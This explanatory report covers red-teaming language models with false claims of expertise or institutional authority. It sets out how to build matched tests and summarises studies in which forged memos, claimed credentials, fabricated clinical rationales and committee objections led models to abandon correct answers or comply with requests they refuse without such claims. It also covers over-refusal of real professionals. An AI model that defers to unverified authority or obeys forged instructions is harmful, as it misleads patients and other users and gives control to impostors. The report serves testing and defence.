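# Testing deployed language models with false claims of expertise or institutional authority

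## What a false claim of authority is and how a test isolates its effect

An authority claim is a statement that a person with expertise or an institution with standing backs an answer, request or order. Chat assistants, search tools and software agents now run on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, and they constantly receive such claims. A user writes that she is a physician, a pasted memo carries the name of a court, or another program reports that the board has approved a payment. The claim is false when that backing does not exist. The system often cannot check, so a false claim may lead it to repeat a wrong answer, give help it should have refused, or take orders from someone with no right to give them. Testers therefore invent such claims and record how systems respond.

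Testing a model with false claims of authority is a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that people can measure the failure and fix it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from the military to cybersecurity and AI. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the definition in a 2023 US executive order, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, as well as attackers. Ordinary users matter here because many false claims of authority involve no deceit, such as when a patient's relative misremembers what the hospital consultant said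 and repeats it.

Either a model or a deployed system may fail such a test. The deployed system is the product people use, which combines the model with its instructions, tools, filters, identity checks and human review. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack aimed at a model alone may not work against the product built on it, and that a tester who ignores the other components will miss weaknesses in them. For example, a model tested alone might accept anyone's claim to be a pharmacist, while the pharmacy's own product checks a staff login first and never relies on the user's word. Or a model tested alone might resist a forged letter but accept it when the product's search tool delivers it labelled as a trusted document. Majumdar and colleagues complain that current red-teaming looks mostly at models and overlooks problems that arise from interactions between models, users and surroundings.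 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that systems which behave safely in simple, controlled settings can often fail in more complex ones.

### Why text cannot prove a credential

A model receives the same text, "I am a cardiologist", whether a cardiologist or a teenager typed it. Adding details such as a licence number or a hospital letterhead does not help much, because anyone can copy them and a model without access to a register has nothing to check them against.

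The sentence may still carry some information. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the writer is a cardiologist after reading it are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio:

P(sentence | cardiologist) ÷ P(sentence | someone else)

A claim to be a cardiologist can be decent evidence in idle conversation, where few people bother to lie and the ratio stays high. When the claim gives access to restricted help, people who want that help will make it about as readily as cardiologists do, so the ratio falls towards 1 and the claim becomes almost worthless as evidence.

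The position of text in the input does not establish its source either. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that language models often struggle to tell the system's own instructions from data supplied by users, so a forged notice in an email or web page can affect the model even though its position should prevent that. A check outside the conversation, such as a login tied to a professional register, does settle the question. Verified access means giving restricted help only to users who have passed such a check. It is a property of the deployed system, and training the model cannot provide it on its own.

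### Evidence, permission and instruction

An authority claim can do three different jobs, and a score that suits one can be meaningless for another.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that a professor of geography says it is Sydney. This is a claim as evidence, because the professor's standing is offered as a reason to accept the answer. The tester knows the right answer is Canberra and can check whether the model switches away from it. The usual measure is the persuasion rate, which is the share of cases where the model switches to the claimed expert's answer, out of those where the two first disagree. The denominator makes a large difference, so readers comparing studies need to know which one each study uses. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right when asked plainly, then switches to an expert's wrong answer on 30 of those 60, it has lost half of its correct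 answers, but its accuracy over the whole set has dropped by 30 percentage points.

A false claim of authority can serve as permission, when someone uses it to obtain help the model would otherwise refuse. For example, a quiz app might withhold the answers until the round ends, and a player might say she is the quizmaster to get them early. The model fails if it gives her the answers, even if the answers are correct. To measure this failure, the tester uses the compliance rate, which is the number of requests the model carries out divided by the number it was given, counting only requests it should refuse. A persuasion rate doesn't apply here because the player and the model don't disagree about any fact.

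A museum has set up its visitor assistant to reply in plain prose, and a visitor pastes in a note, supposedly from the director, ordering all replies in rhyme. If the assistant starts to rhyme, the note has worked as a claim as instruction, meaning it has changed whose orders or which rules the system follows. Whether this is a failure depends on where the order came from, not on its content, since the museum is free to order rhymes. One accepted order can govern every later step, so a tester has to follow the whole record of replies and actions instead of grading a single answer. The stakes are higher in cases such as the regulatory changes that testers fabricated for a prescription chatbot in Utah.

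A single sentence can both offer evidence and give an instruction, as in "The head of pharmacy says this dose is standard, so add it to the order." A system might reject the statement about the dose yet still place the order, so testers learn more from scoring separately whether it accepts the statement and whether it follows the instruction.

### Deference to a source and agreement with the user

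Language models also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, which makes the effect of a claimed title harder to isolate. When a user says "I'm a doctor and the answer is B" and the model switches to B, the medical title may have caused the switch, or the model may have agreed only because the user suggested B.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) kept the wrong answer to a trivia question fixed and changed only who endorsed it. One version credited the answer to a "verified source", and another to a user who claimed expertise. In seven of the eight models tested, a single note crediting the wrong answer to a verified source overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. The source had a larger effect than the user in most models, but OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini 3.1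 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers with either.

They then looked inside several models whose internal parameters are public. As such a model processes text, it represents each part of it as a long list of numbers, a vector *h*. Kumar and Chopra averaged the difference between these vectors with and without a source's wrong endorsement, which gave them a direction *v* (scaled to length 1) associated with the source. Then they removed that component while the model was answering:

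*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

The researchers built a second direction in the same way from user endorsements. In the model Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by about 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the user by 42 points and with the source by 11. Two other model families showed the same pattern. In a fourth, OLMo-2, the experiment could not separate the source's effect from a more general one.

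The two endorsements differed in stated certainty as well as in speaker. The user was only "pretty sure", while the source was "verified", which may explain part of the behavioural gap. The removal results are harder to explain that way. They also mean that developers who train a model not to give in to its users cannot assume it will resist a forged document.

### The cost of ignoring every claim

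Many authority claims are true, and true ones are often useful, so a model that disregards them all loses useful information, even if this might seem safer to a developer. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave models exam questions with a one-line endorsement attached, and correct endorsements from high-ranking experts generally raised accuracy. This is weak evidence of good judgement, since a model that always copied the endorsed answer would get every question right when the endorsements were correct and every question wrong when they were not. But it does show what a model would lose by ignoring expert opinion when its own answer is poor.

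Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. When a claim of expertise serves as permission, over-refusal harms real professionals. A hospital pharmacist needs to know at what dose a drug becomes toxic, and a suggestion to consult a pharmacist doesn't help her. A test therefore needs both harmful and legitimate requests, and it needs to count how many harmful ones the model answers and how many legitimate ones it refuses. If the test counted only compliance with harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

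A model that sees only the text cannot be trained to help an honest pharmacist and refuse an impostor who types the same words, so testers cannot reasonably ask for that. Designers have to choose an answer that would be acceptable for anyone likely to send that text, and put anything beyond it behind verified access. Testers can ask for more when a claim of expertise is offered as evidence that an answer is correct, because the model can compare that answer with everything else it has learned about the question.

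### The nurses and the telephone

People also comply with false claims of authority. In 1966 Charles Hofling's team had an unknown "Dr Smith" telephone 22 night nurses at a psychiatric hospital and tell them to give a drug at twice the maximum dose on its label. The drug was a harmless placebo. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 began to comply before an observer stopped them. Hofling's team didn't vary the call, so the result can't show that the doctor's title caused the nurses to comply. Telephone orders were common on the wards, and about half of the nurses who complied had not noticed the overdose. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson used a real physician's name and a familiar drug, and let nurses consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give the overdose, but because three things changed at once, the result can't show which of them mattered.

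### Building the matched test

A matched test isolates the effect of a false authority claim by comparing the same case with and without the claim and holding everything else fixed. For example, an assistant that answers questions about household medicines would be asked the same question twice, once with the claim and once without it.

The tester first fixes the wording of the question, the version of the model, its standing instructions and its tools. Each run begins in a fresh conversation so that nothing carries over. The tester also has to decide how to handle randomness, because models usually choose their words partly by chance and may answer the same question safely once and unsafely the next time. Mammen and colleagues removed chance by always taking the model's most probable answer. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable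 Requests*, kept it and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, request and wording. The first method needs fewer runs and gives less noisy results, but the second is closer to what users of a product experience.

The tester next has to define an unsafe output, before anyone has seen results. For the medicines assistant, it could be any reply that recommends more than the maximum dose on the label. A tester who settles the definition afterwards can adjust it, even unintentionally, until the claim appears to matter. Many outputs fall between safe and unsafe, and Meincke and colleagues found that newer models often hedge where older ones would refuse or comply outright. They used a judge model, a language model that grades the outputs of the model under test, to rate replies as no, partial or full compliance, and compared its ratings with those of two people (the correlation was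 about 0.73). Grading errors distort the comparison least when they affect both versions of a case equally, which is a good reason to hide from the grader which version produced the reply.

The tester then runs each case without an authority claim, as a baseline, and again with the claim added. The claim should be short, always appear in the same place, and contain no argument. Mammen and colleagues appended one line in a uniform format that stated only who thought which answer was right. If the line had also included a physician's reasons, those reasons could have changed the answer, and the test would not have isolated the effect of the physician's authority.

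Testers often leave out one more version of the prompt, a control sentence of the same form as the claim but with an irrelevant identity. If the claim says that the user is a hospital pharmacist, the control can say that the user is a landscape gardener. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change the output. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told nine models that they had a certain name or favourite colour, then set them tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. These details should not have affected performance, but in the worst cases it fell by almost 30 percentage points. That figure comes from the most damaging details, which described the model and not a user, so it does not predict the effect of a user's false credential, but it is still ample reason to include the control.

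When a claim of authority is used as evidence for an answer, the control speaker, such as a gardener, should endorse the same wrong answer as the expert, because merely naming an answer can make a model more likely to give it. The control may change very little, but a tester cannot know that beforehand. When Kumar and Chopra inserted a factual note in the same format as their endorsements, it overturned at most 2.9% of answers.

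### A worked example

Suppose the tester runs 100 cases in all three versions and gets these invented results.

| Version of the case | Unsafe outputs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No claim (baseline) | 8 |
| Irrelevant identity (gardener) | 15 |
| False expert identity (pharmacist) | 20 |

The raw effect of the false claim is 20 − 8 = 12 percentage points. Claiming to be a gardener, which gives a user no authority over medicines, added 15 − 8 = 7 of those points, so expertise accounts for the remaining 20 − 15 = 5. A report that attributed all 12 points to deference to experts would more than double the true figure. It would also point the developers towards the wrong fix, since most of the effect comes from the model becoming less careful whenever users describe themselves.

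Five cases in a hundred could be due to chance. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, excludes every case that came out the same with the gardener and the pharmacist. It then compares how many of the remaining cases were unsafe only with the pharmacist and how many were unsafe only with the gardener. If expertise made no difference, the two counts should be about equal, and the test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

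The totals of 15 and 20 are not enough to run the test, because different sets of changes can produce the same net difference. If five cases turned unsafe and none turned safe, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. If fifteen turned unsafe and ten turned safe, it would do so about 42% of the time, and the apparent effect of expertise may well be noise. Testers therefore need to keep the result of every case. Kumar and Chopra used the pairing differently in their removal experiments, resampling the matched items 10,000 times to see how much each estimated change might vary.

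### What a control can change

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that asked GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, to insult the user, which it tends to refuse to do. The model complied with the bare request in 19% of conversations. Compliance was 32% when the user added that a man with no knowledge of AI had promised the model's help, and 72% when the promise came from a famous AI developer. So 13 points of the 53-point increase came with a sentence that carried no authority. The other 40 points may overstate the effect of authority, because describing the man as ignorant of AI may itself have lowered compliance.

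The 2026 study, which asked three newer models about making regulated substances, used a tighter control. Its authority test placed a famous scientist and a stranger in the same short scene and changed only which of them asked the question, so the famous name appeared in both versions. Compliance was 25% when the stranger asked and 35% when the scientist did, a 10-point increase. In another part of the study, Meincke and colleagues asked the same models the question without a scene, and compliance was 47%. If a tester had compared the scientist's version only with that bare question, her authority would appear to have lowered compliance by 12 points. The scene is role-play, and a user who presents a false credential as real might get a different result.

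## Wrong exam answers endorsed by students, lawyers and physicians

Every multiple-choice exam question has a known right answer, so exams are convenient for testing authority claims used as evidence. In *Trust Me, I'm an Expert*, the first version of *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) used them to measure how much the claimed expert's rank matters. They tested 11 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), each with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They classed five as reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

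The questions came from four datasets: AQuA-RAT (algebra problems), LEXam (law exams, English questions only), and MedMCQA and MedQA (medical exams). In law, the four ranks of endorser were undergraduate law student, third-year law student, law clerk and senior legal counsel. In medicine, they were first-year medical student, third-year medical student, chief medical resident and board-certified physician. The mathematics ranks ranged from high-school student to professor.

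Each question appeared in nine versions. The baseline version had no endorsement. Each of the four ranks endorsed the correct answer in one version and an incorrect answer in another. The lowest rank serves roughly the same purpose as the gardener in the earlier example.

### Three measures

The change in accuracy compares the share of right answers with and without the endorsement:

ΔAcc = Acc(endorsed) − Acc(baseline)

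The robustness rate is the share of the *N* questions on which the model gives the same answer *ŷ* both times, right or wrong:

RR = (1/*N*) Σ 1(*ŷ*(baseline) = *ŷ*(endorsed))

Suppose a model answers six of ten questions correctly, and the tester then adds a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer to each question. Three right answers become wrong, one wrong answer becomes right, and one wrong answer changes to a different wrong answer. The model now has four right answers, so ΔAcc is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Five of the ten answers stayed the same, so the robustness rate is 0.5. ΔAcc understates the effect of the endorsements because they changed five answers but reduced the number of right answers by only two.

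Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and a low value means high confidence:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ  and  Δ*H* = *H*(endorsed) − *H*(baseline)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four options, the entropy of this distribution is 1.28 (using natural logarithms). If an endorsement shifts the probabilities to 0.1, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.05, entropy falls to 0.71, so Δ*H* is −0.57. The model has become more confident, whether or not the option it now favours is right.

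### A physician against a first-year student

DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, answered 54.3% of the MedQA questions correctly at baseline. Endorsements changed its results as follows.

| Claimed endorser | ΔAcc, right answer endorsed | ΔAcc, wrong answer endorsed | Δ*H*, wrong answer endorsed | Robustness, wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
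| First-year medical student | −0.127 | −0.019 | +0.131 | 0.800 |
| Third-year medical student | −0.049 | −0.033 | +0.110 | 0.797 |
| Chief medical resident | +0.116 | −0.093 | +0.109 | 0.758 |
| Board-certified physician | +0.381 | −0.356 | −0.261 | 0.386 |

When a physician endorsed the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 18.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the endorsement steered the model toward the wrong answer rather than just confusing it. The model got at least 65% of the questions it had answered correctly wrong, compared with a small share when the endorser was a first-year student. Its confidence rose only when the endorser was a physician and fell with the three lower ranks, as one might hope when someone disagrees.

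In the first row, accuracy fell by 12.7 points when a first-year student endorsed the *right* answer, far more than when the student endorsed a wrong one. Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern on MedQA. These models may treat a beginner's choice as a sign that the option is wrong. If so, the gap between student and physician partly reflects distrust of students as well as deference to physicians.

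Whether deferring to the physician is a mistake depends on how often physicians are right. If a share *q* of their endorsements is correct, the model's accuracy changes by 0.381*q* − 0.356(1 − *q*), which is a gain when *q* is above about 0.48. A real physician would probably exceed that threshold on a medical licensing exam. For Phi-4-Reasoning, which had the highest MedQA baseline (69.5%), the threshold rises to about 0.57, because a more accurate model has more correct answers to lose. Deference could therefore improve accuracy with real physicians, but an impostor can endorse a wrong answer every time.

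### Law, where the ranks do not line up

The law dataset comes from *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 340 University of Zurich exams covering Swiss, European and international law. Mammen and colleagues found these changes in accuracy when the endorsed answer was wrong.

| Model (baseline accuracy) | Undergraduate law student | Third-year law student | Law clerk | Senior legal counsel |
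|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning (0.499) | −0.183 | −0.204 | −0.354 | −0.441 |
| Gemma-3-12B (0.460) | −0.147 | −0.254 | −0.215 | −0.397 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B (0.415) | −0.176 | −0.150 | −0.179 | −0.270 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (0.368) | −0.162 | −0.153 | −0.292 | −0.288 |
| Mistral-7B (0.297) | −0.195 | −0.210 | −0.207 | −0.229 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.270) | +0.197 | +0.179 | +0.006 | −0.034 |
| Phi-4 (0.249) | +0.213 | +0.139 | +0.019 | −0.011 |
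| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think (0.241) | −0.126 | −0.141 | −0.200 | −0.184 |

Mammen and colleagues describe a clear hierarchy in every domain. The law results support this at the extremes, where all 11 models did worse with a wrong answer endorsed by a senior counsel than with one endorsed by an undergraduate. But accuracy fell at every step up in rank in only four models. Although some of the reversals are tiny, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell about four points more with a third-year student's endorsement than with a law clerk's. The ranking may partly explain the reversals, because "law clerk" can mean a graduate who assists a judge or a student with an office job.

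Mistral-7B, by contrast, lost 22.9 points when a senior counsel endorsed the wrong answer and 19.5 when an undergraduate did, so nearly all of the drop came from a tendency to copy any endorsed answer. Training it to be sceptical of senior lawyers would therefore recover very few of those points.

### Models that improve when an expert misleads them

Phi-4's score on LEXam rose 21.3 points when an undergraduate endorsed a wrong answer. Its score on MedQA rose 17.3 points when a physician endorsed one, and the model changed its answer on 80% of the questions. A baseline that is too low is a more likely explanation for these gains than misleading endorsements making the model better at law and medicine.

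Mammen and colleagues took each answer directly from the model's output probabilities. This may cut off a reasoning model before it has written any working, and it can misread a model that would normally open its reply with something other than an option letter. Several baselines look suspicious for this reason. On MedQA, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 25.7%, Phi-4 27.2% and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think 27.7%, all close to chance. Phi-4 also scored 24.9% on LEXam in the endorsement study, about chance with four options. But when Fan and colleagues prompted Phi-4 to work through its legal reasoning on questions with 16 options, it got 21.4% right, compared with about 6% for guessing. Its LEXam score is therefore a poor measure of how much law it knows.

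The same doubt applies to Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 31.3% on MedQA. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers and a colleague, reported a baseline of roughly 60% for this model on the same exam. The later test compared only the probabilities of the option letters, after an instruction to reply with a letter alone. If the earlier test failed to capture what a model knew, an added line of almost any content might have raised its score by steering it towards a proper answer.

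A baseline near chance can also hide deference, because the model has few correct answers to lose. The best evidence in the study therefore comes from results with high baselines, such as those for Phi-4-Reasoning and Gemma-2-9B on MedQA. In these results, accuracy fell far more when a physician endorsed the wrong answer than when a student did.

Joswin and colleagues strengthened this evidence in a follow-up that used the same four medical ranks and had all of them endorse the same wrong answer. The physician's endorsement cut accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. However, it is unclear which questions these figures cover. Joswin and colleagues describe them as results on questions the model had answered correctly at baseline, where baseline accuracy should be 100%, but compare them with a baseline of about 60%.

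Joswin and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step. In one case, Gemma-2-9B correctly reasoned that a diabetic patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, which listed it as high. In another, Qwen3-8B recognised the caramel smell of a baby's urine as a sign of maple syrup urine disease, but when a physician endorsed an answer that fitted another disorder, it attributed the smell to that disorder instead. They chose these cases because they are easy to follow. The cases show that written reasoning can fail to protect a model, but not how often it fails, so the claim that reasoning models are as susceptible as others still needs a proper test.

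### "I am an expert" and "an expert thinks"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), however, found in *When Truth Is Overridden* that claimed expertise hardly mattered. Seven small models agreed with users' wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average. When the users also described themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced experts, the level they claimed changed each model's agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points.

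Joswin and colleagues offer three explanations for the conflict. Wang's team described levels of skill, while Joswin's team named recognised professional ranks. Wang's team paired expertise with questions at random, so a specialist in one subject might give an opinion on another. Finally, Wang's users gave their own opinions, while the prompts in the exam studies reported the opinion of a third person, the physician.

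The last explanation has the best independent support. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions and varied how the user presented an answer. Accuracy differed by at most two points between users who claimed expertise in the subject, in another subject, or in none. But when the user reported that an expert in the area had given the wrong answer, accuracy fell 16 points below the baseline. Neither version named a professional rank, and the first included users who claimed relevant expertise, so rank and subject cannot explain the difference. The largest drop, 29 points, came when the user presented the wrong answer as a belief shared with the model ("we think"), without invoking any authority.

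A tester who only types "I am a physician" could therefore conclude that a medical assistant is safe, even though a pasted note about a physician's opinion would mislead it. The kind of authority cited also matters, since the prestige of the named journal made hardly any difference in tests with invented research.

### Subtracting expertise from a model

If deference to experts corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations, developers might be able to turn it down. Mammen and colleagues tried this with 100 questions from science, medicine and law. For each they produced four correct answers, written in the styles of the four ranks. They ran these through a model, recorded its activations *h*, and took the average difference between the highest and lowest rank:

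*v* = mean *h*(highest rank) − mean *h*(lowest rank)

The researchers subtracted this direction from the model's activations as it answered the exam questions (*h*′ = *h* − *v*). This tended to work best in the middle third of the layers. Every steered model became more accurate when wrong answers were endorsed, though by varying amounts, and baseline accuracy changed little. Adding the direction instead made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive.

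The direction *v* may capture formality as much as expertise, because the expert answers were formal and the novice answers chatty, with phrases such as "kinda like". The training examples were also rough. For example, one sample pair filed under medicine is about how neural networks store information.

The follow-up seems to contradict the steering result. Joswin and colleagues calculated the change in activations caused by a physician's endorsement separately for each question, at the layer where the endorsed answer overtakes the correct one. When they added that change to the same question without an endorsement, the model switched to the endorsed answer in 63% to 82% of the cases where the real endorsement had worked. The average change over all questions worked at most 7% of the time, no better than a random vector. They concluded that deference is tied to the content of each question,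 which rules out simple fixes that apply the same change to every question.

That conclusion goes too far. A change calculated for one question includes information about which option the physician chose, and averaging over many questions removes that information. The first experiment's prompts contained no endorsement, so a general tendency to trust experts would have had no endorsed answer to favor. In a second experiment, Joswin and colleagues left an endorsement from a student or resident in the prompt, and the average difference between physician and student still had almost no effect, which is better evidence for their view. But both experiments added a direction to create deference, whereas a developer would want to remove one to reduce it. Kumar and Chopra did this successfully with an averaged direction.

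Even if steering works, it can also make a model less likely to accept an expert's correct answer. Baseline accuracy cannot reveal this, because no expert is involved at baseline. To test for it, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, included questions that models first got wrong, then had a user or a trustworthy source supply the correct answer. They tried steering against sycophancy on two open-weight models, and instructions against it on those two and four large commercial ones. Models that followed users less after these changes also followed trustworthy sources less, and the correlation between the two declines was 0.90 for the open-weight models and 0.87 for the commercial ones.

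The commercial models differed in the same way before anyone intervened. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted suggestions from trustworthy sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. These figures don't show good judgement in either model, which would mean following sources when they deserve it and resisting them otherwise. A developer who steers a model to defer less to experts should therefore test it with both correct and wrong endorsements, and report the change for each.

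### Exam options and professional work

The number of answer options affects a model's exam score. When Fan and colleagues kept the legal questions the same but raised the number of options from 4 to 32, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 69% to 36% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 22%. They warn that ordinary multiple-choice tests may overstate legal ability. Each wrong option in LEXam combines statements and contains at least one error, so an endorsed wrong answer may be mostly right, and a model that accepts it has not necessarily accepted bad law.

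Lawyers and physicians mostly work without a list of options. They have to identify the problem, find the relevant rule or diagnosis, and explain their answer, and a colleague who disagrees will usually give a reason. On LEXam's open questions, which require that kind of reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10 out of 100, Phi-4 38.5, Gemma-3-12B 41.3 and GPT-5 70.2. Few law firms would rely on the first three, so those models' deference to a senior counsel matters mainly as a hint about stronger systems. Researchers have since tested larger hosted models with claims from senior clinicians.

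## Senior doctors and hospital committees in clinical decisions

Doctors who consult a language model often already suspect a diagnosis, or have heard one from a colleague. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how telling the model about that diagnosis affects its answer. They gave three models 308 cases from MedBullets, a collection of multiple-choice questions about as hard as the later stages of the US medical licensing exam. Each case had five options. With no clinician's opinion attached, GPT-4o got 71.4% right, Qwen3.7-plus 75.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 80.8%. Several of the study's most striking results come only from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

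Zhu and colleagues used two kinds of conversation. In single-turn tests, the model received the case and the clinician's answer together, as if a doctor had typed in a suspected diagnosis along with the symptoms. The researchers compared its response with the one it gave in a separate run without the clinician's answer. In multi-turn tests, the model answered the case and then received a message disagreeing with it, as if a doctor had disputed its reply.

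Many of the tests measured both correct-to-wrong and wrong-to-correct changes. A correct-to-wrong test uses cases the model answers correctly and has the clinician endorse a wrong option, while a wrong-to-correct test uses cases the model gets wrong and has the clinician endorse the right option. A tester who measured only correct-to-wrong changes would give the best score to a model that never changed its answer.

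### Rank, workplace and a perfect record

In the single-turn test of rank, only the clinician's title differed between versions of a case. It produced these persuasion rates.

| Model | Medical student | Resident | Attending physician | Domain specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

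GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 followed higher ranks more often, much as Joswin and colleagues found with exam questions and smaller models. When a specialist endorsed the right option, GPT-4o's accuracy rose 10.1 points above its baseline and Claude Sonnet 5's rose 8.8. When a student endorsed the same option, their accuracy fell by 3.2 and 4.2 points, respectively. A specialist's endorsement of a wrong option lowered their accuracy by 6.5 and 5.9 points.

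These losses probably understate the danger because Zhu and colleagues averaged results over all four wrong options, some of which may have fit the patient poorly. A real colleague's mistake is usually more plausible than an option picked without regard to the symptoms.

Some of the smaller differences between ranks may have little to do with seniority. GPT-4o's persuasion rate was 7.6% for a female physician and 5.0% for a male one, and 6.4% for a physician from the United States and 4.3% for one from Cameroon. The 2.2-point gap between a resident and an attending physician is about the same size, so it is weak evidence of deference to rank. The further 7.4 points for a specialist are stronger evidence.

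GPT-4o's persuasion rate was 6.6% for a physician at a prestigious academic centre and 2.8% for one at a rural hospital. When a physician endorsed a wrong option, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy stayed 0.6 to 1.5 points above the baseline at all three kinds of hospital tested. Its accuracy did fall when a specialist endorsed a wrong option, so a test that varied only the hospital's name would have missed this weakness.

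Zhu and colleagues also gave the models a record of the physician's performance on nine earlier cases, without showing them the cases themselves. When the record listed all nine of the physician's diagnoses as correct, GPT-4o's persuasion rate rose from 5.4% with no record to 18.8%. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 4.1% to 16.6%, and Qwen3.7-plus's from 6.8% to 9.0%. The physician with a perfect record overturned 12.0% of GPT-4o's correct answers and 11.1% of Claude Sonnet 5's.

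The message that listed the physician as right on all nine cases also listed the model as wrong on all nine, so the test can't show how much each claim contributed to the increase. Following the physician would be sensible if the record were true. The mistake is relying on a record that anyone could have typed, which a hospital could prevent by supplying the figures from its own logs.

### A reason persuades more than a title

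Clinicians who disagree usually explain why. To imitate this, Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o that a wrong option was correct and asked it to write a justification, which they later presented to it as a clinician's view. To test whether GPT-4o would change a wrong answer to the correct one, they used the explanation that came with the question. They ran this multi-turn test only on GPT-4o.

| What accompanied the clinician's answer | Correct answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected |
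|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| A senior title | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| A rationale | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| A senior title and a rationale | 38.7% | 97.8% |

A fabricated rationale with no title attached overturned almost a third of the correct answers. Adding a title raised the share overturned by 2.6 percentage points without a rationale and by 7.5 points with one. The rationales may have been unusually effective on GPT-4o, because GPT-4o wrote them.

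Citing a source affects models differently from giving a reason. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) describes 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models and 500 health questions, each paired with a false claim that a physician had checked. When a user disputed a correct answer without citing anything, the models switched to the false claim 8.7% of the time. The rate fell to 6.6% when the user cited an invented journal article, and to 5.7% when the user cited an expert consensus based on invented guidelines. When the false claim came with the original question, however, invented sources raised the rate from 2.0% to as much as 3.1%.

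Ping and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of two of the models. When the challenge came after they had answered, these models devoted 24.1% of their reasoning sentences to assessing the user's claim and sources, compared with 18.2% otherwise. That extra scrutiny may be enough to expose an invented journal article but not a detailed medical argument, which could explain why Zhu's rationales succeeded in the same kind of conversation.

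### Committees and guidelines

GPT-4o changed only 1.4% of its correct answers when a single physician disagreed and named a wrong diagnosis. The rate rose to 22.0% with three physicians who agreed with one another, and to 24.1% with a hospital's clinical review committee. Zhu and colleagues also tested all three models with messages that called the answer wrong without proposing another.

| Who disagreed | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
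|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Three physicians | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| Hospital review committee | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned about two in five of its correct diagnoses because three unnamed physicians had objected, even though it was not told what they objected to or what they would have diagnosed. GPT-4o was influenced most by the committee, while the other two models were influenced more by the three physicians. Part of the effect may come from the number of people objecting rather than their medical standing, because no version of the test had three people without medical training object. In Seo's tests, too, a belief presented as shared did more damage than an expert's opinion.

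Adding a sentence that said the current clinical guideline supported the model's original answer removed nearly all of this pressure. With that sentence included, no group overturned more than 1.3% of correct answers in any model. The models did not look up the guideline, so they were accepting one unverified authority over another. The guideline always supported the correct answer in this experiment. Zhu and colleagues did not test messages that cited a guideline in favour of the wrong diagnosis, as someone trying to mislead the model would.

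Giving the model the verified answer in its standing instructions helped less in Ping's trials. Users who disputed a correct reply still got the model to change it 6.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% without the verified answer. Zhu's sentence about the guideline may have worked better because it came in the same message as the objection and directly contradicted it.

### Pressure over several rounds

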